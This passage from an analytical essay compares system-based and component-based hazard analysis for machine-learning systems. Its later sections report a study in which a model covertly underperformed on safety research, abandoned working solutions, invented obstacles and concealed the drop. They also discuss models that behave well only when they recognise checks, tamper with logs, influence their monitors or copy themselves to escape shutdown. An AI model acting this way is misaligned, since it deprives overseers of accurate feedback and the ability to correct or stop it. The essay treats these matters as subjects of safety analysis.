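Differences between analysts also make it harder to compare methods. McCormack, Read and colleagues (2023) found in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* that STPA matched a benchmark analysis better than three other system methods did. But a different analyst applied each method, so the result may reflect the analysts' skill rather than the methods. Hulme reports in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* that none of the three methods tested, including CAST, reached satisfactory agreement with an expert analysis.

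One remedy is to combine several people's work. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a related method and found that individual participants did poorly, but their pooled analyses matched an expert analysis significantly better. Pooling also collects everyone's false alarms. This is often acceptable in hazard analysis, because a missed hazard can kill someone, while a false alarm takes only an hour to discuss.

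These experiments did not include FMEA, which also relies on judgement, so they do not show that a component method would be more consistent. They do weaken Jatho and colleagues' claim that STPA finds hazards "mechanically". They also do not show whether organisations that use STPA on ML systems have fewer losses. To find out, researchers would have to follow similar products into use, some analysed with STPA and some not, and count the harms that each method had predicted or missed.

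### Causes inside the model

A system analyst usually treats an ML model as one box on a diagram. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. Only two covered the system's development as well as its operation, and none looked inside the model.

Records of a system's operation can leave the cause of a hazard unexplained. If a car brakes too late for a cyclist, the records show the delay but may not show whether it came from mislabelled training images, the wrong training objective or the structure of the network. Qi and colleagues therefore extended the hazard analysis method to include data preparation, training and the separate layers of a neural network. They argue that this wider coverage can reveal more unsafe control actions and causes. That is likely, but the additional findings are useful only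 if they are real hazards that engineers can do something about.

Layers are also hard to analyse as ordinary parts, because no single layer has a function such as "recognise cyclists". A research scientist in the 2022 interviews made this point about FMEA, saying that in larger models "the boundaries are not there anymore". Other interviewees said it would be just as hard to draw a control structure for the inside of a model.

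In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated delivery drone controlled by a single neural network, which had learned to fly the whole route by trial and error. Because there was no separate navigation or landing program to analyse, they divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and tested the trained network on each phase. They varied conditions such as the wind, sensor noise and the delay before the drone responds, to find the point at which the drone comes too close to an obstacle.

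The first step of their analysis is ordinary STPA, which identifies hazards such as passing within 25 centimetres of an obstacle. For the fourth step, the researchers find the loss scenarios by testing the component experimentally instead of reasoning about a control structure. They use the system analysis to decide what to test for, but only the test can show when the network fails. They acknowledge that this cannot guarantee safety, since nobody can test every combination of wind, noise and delay.

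### Analyses written by language models

Much of STPA is tedious, because analysts have to consider every control action in several ways. A language model could do this repetitive work and make the method cheap enough for ordinary products. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool in which a model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. The tool then creates four blank entries for each control action, one for each way it could be unsafe, and the model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply.

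The tool was run with five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. The tool allows at most four per control action, so GPT-4o could have reached its average with 12 control actions, whereas Claude needed at least 46. The blank entries prevent a model from skipping a type of error, but a model can still draw a control structure that leaves out much of the system.

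Tetteh and colleagues retested four models with other random seeds, and the number of entries changed little. The entries themselves may still have differed between runs. It is also unclear from the counts how many of Claude's 183 entries were real hazards, or how many real hazards GPT-4o missed.

Language models also make mistakes that a human expert would be less likely to make, such as citing safety standards that do not exist. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 rules against such mistakes and tested them on 20 requests designed to provoke bad answers. With the rules, the average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference.

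Using a better model also helped. When the tool analysed its own design under identical instructions, two strong models together covered all eight principles the researchers had derived for governing tools like it, such as keeping a log of every request. Two weaker models covered three. The researchers checked coverage by searching for keywords, which shows whether the analysis mentioned a topic but not whether it dealt with it well.

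A first run suggested that the models covered all eight principles only under the strongest set of instructions, but the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with less randomness in the models' answers. Anyone who relies on a single run of such a tool could be misled in the same way. Four of the five models in the main comparison were at least a year and a half old by late 2026, so current models may do considerably better. For now, a language model is a good source of hazards for an engineer to check, but its output is weak evidence that the list is complete.

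### When one model is the main cause

Component explanations also have support outside FMEA. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) describes a problem that lay mainly in one model. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, so OpenAI gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as research into making AI more capable, but only about 10 per cent when it was framed as safety research. It did not report that it was doing less.

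An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Since the tasks were matched, the difference came from a tendency Astra acquired in training. If OpenAI removed it, the model would stop secretly doing worse work, even if OpenAI changed nothing else. This counts against the strong reading of the system view, which holds that hazards come from interaction rather than component failure.

A system theorist can point out that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Researchers unaware of the behaviour may conclude that a promising safety technique does not work, and would then be acting on false feedback. The gap also grew during reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards some of a model's outputs, so the developer's control loop helped to produce the gap.

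Although these points explain how the tendency developed and why it could do harm unnoticed, the model remains an important cause. Better monitors would have alerted the researchers not to trust the results, but the work would still have been missing. OpenAI associates the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and says that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. A refusal would also have left the work undone, but it would have given the staff accurate feedback.

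OpenAI measured the gap between framings with a component test. Testers first had to know which comparison to make, as with the health-cost score that ranked Black patients below equally ill White patients. A test that used only one kind of framing would have produced a lower or higher score without revealing the problem.

### Better drivers and fewer injuries

Improving a component can also prevent harm on a large scale. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Cities did not have to redesign their streets or retrain other drivers first.

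Waymo has an interest in this result, and the comparison depends on what counts as a comparable driver. The comparison also does not isolate the software, because the company replaced a human driver with a program, sensors, remote staff, a maintenance team and rules about where the cars may go. The injury rate measures that whole system on real streets, as system theorists recommend. A good score for the driving software in a simulator would have been much weaker evidence.

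An injury rate also leaves out some losses. An ambulance delayed 40 minutes by a stalled taxi does not count as an injury crash. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure, although Waymo said nobody was hurt. Still, such events would have to do a great deal of harm to offset an 82 per cent reduction. A city that waited for a complete system analysis before allowing the cars might have had more injuries in the meantime.

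The importance of interaction may depend on how reliable the components are. Suppose a new kind of machine injures 100 people a year, 90 because of faulty parts and 10 because of interactions between sound ones. Engineers then prevent nine-tenths of the injuries from faulty parts, leaving 9. Interactions now cause 10 of the 19 remaining injuries, just over half, even though they injure no more people than before.

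Many of Leveson's examples come from aviation, spaceflight and the chemical industry, where engineers have spent decades making parts reliable. Her claim that most software-related accidents come from interaction could be right for those industries but not for a new product whose model often makes mistakes. Improving that model might at first prevent more harm than system analysis, which would become more valuable as the model improved.

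Component tests also have practical advantages. A hospital can run the same test on three suppliers' models and compare the results, or repeat it after every update. Hazard analyses by different teams are harder to compare, because part of the difference would come from the analysts. A test also measures how often a model errs, which STPA could not do for the drug-risk score.

A repeatable test can still be wrong in the same way every time. The model that seems best in the laboratory may be the one whose scores nurses misread most often. If the hospital can afford only to test the model or to analyse the ward at first, the choice should depend on how often the model errs and how quickly somebody would notice.

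### A component that can influence its overseers

Unlike the water in a tank, some components might try to mislead the people who control them. A model that can write code, send messages and persuade people could affect the monitors, managers and regulators who are supposed to control it.

Leveson's framework already covers people, who have aims and sometimes hide things. Jatho and colleagues suggested examining control loops in reverse where people adapt to a score, and an analyst could do the same for a model. But the framework reflects its engineering origins. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* notes that critics have faulted CAST's list of control and feedback failures for its engineering basis, and suggests developing a new list for intentional or social systems.

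The main difference is that a component with aims can make its errors depend on whether it is being checked. Suppose a model does careless work on 10 per cent of its tasks, and its developer checks 1,000 of them. If the carelessness is unrelated to the checks, the developer finds about 100 bad results. Now suppose the model recognises 90 per cent of the checks and works properly whenever it does. The developer finds about 10 bad results and concludes that the rate is 1 per cent. Checking 100,000 tasks the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

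This undermines any method that relies on failure rates. The likelihood score in an FMEA assumes that a part fails at some rate under given conditions, but a component that chooses when to fail has no fixed rate. STPA is less affected because analysts using it consider the worst case and do not need a probability, though they have to include the component's own choices in that worst case. In this example, the developer could examine a random sample of tasks after they were finished, so that the model had no check to recognise while doing them. The developer would also have to prevent the model from altering the records.

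In an essay with the same title as Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, a risk analyst at the Future of Life Foundation applies Leveson's framework to this problem. The analyst argues that AI can act on every level of the hierarchy that controls it, so safety becomes a security problem with a possible opponent. Altered logs would stop a company from observing its system. Lobbying could distort a regulator's understanding or decisions. A model that copied itself to other computers would be out of reach of people who wanted to switch it off.

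One success can also make the next easier. If a model's advice persuaded a company to relax its monitoring, the model could more easily act unnoticed, and the company would have less information for reconsidering that decision. The essay therefore argues that loss of control can build up through several breaches. By the same reasoning, control can also improve, since people could use other AI systems to detect manipulation or to help a slow regulator keep up.

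Security analysts have adapted STPA before. Five of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues surveyed covered security as well as safety. Those methods look mainly for attacks from outside, but a company deliberately gives its own model access to its code and records. A control structure can also become outdated while the system is running. If a model starts to write the software that monitors it, it gains influence over one of its controllers, and the original diagram does not show that influence.

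Research on the component has a clear advantage when the hazard is a model that deceives its overseers. A model with no tendency to deceive would remove the hazard at its source, whereas each outside control has to work against whatever the model tries. But the developer needs evidence that the tendency is absent, and a model that recognises tests could distort that evidence.

GPT-6 Astra's worse work on safety research is a mild example. Developers use such research to learn how to control later models, so the model was slightly weakening their ability to control those models. OpenAI has not found the exact cause, and its report does not establish that the model intended this effect, but the hazard exists whether or not it did. A company that relies on a model for safety research needs a way to check the results without relying on the same model.
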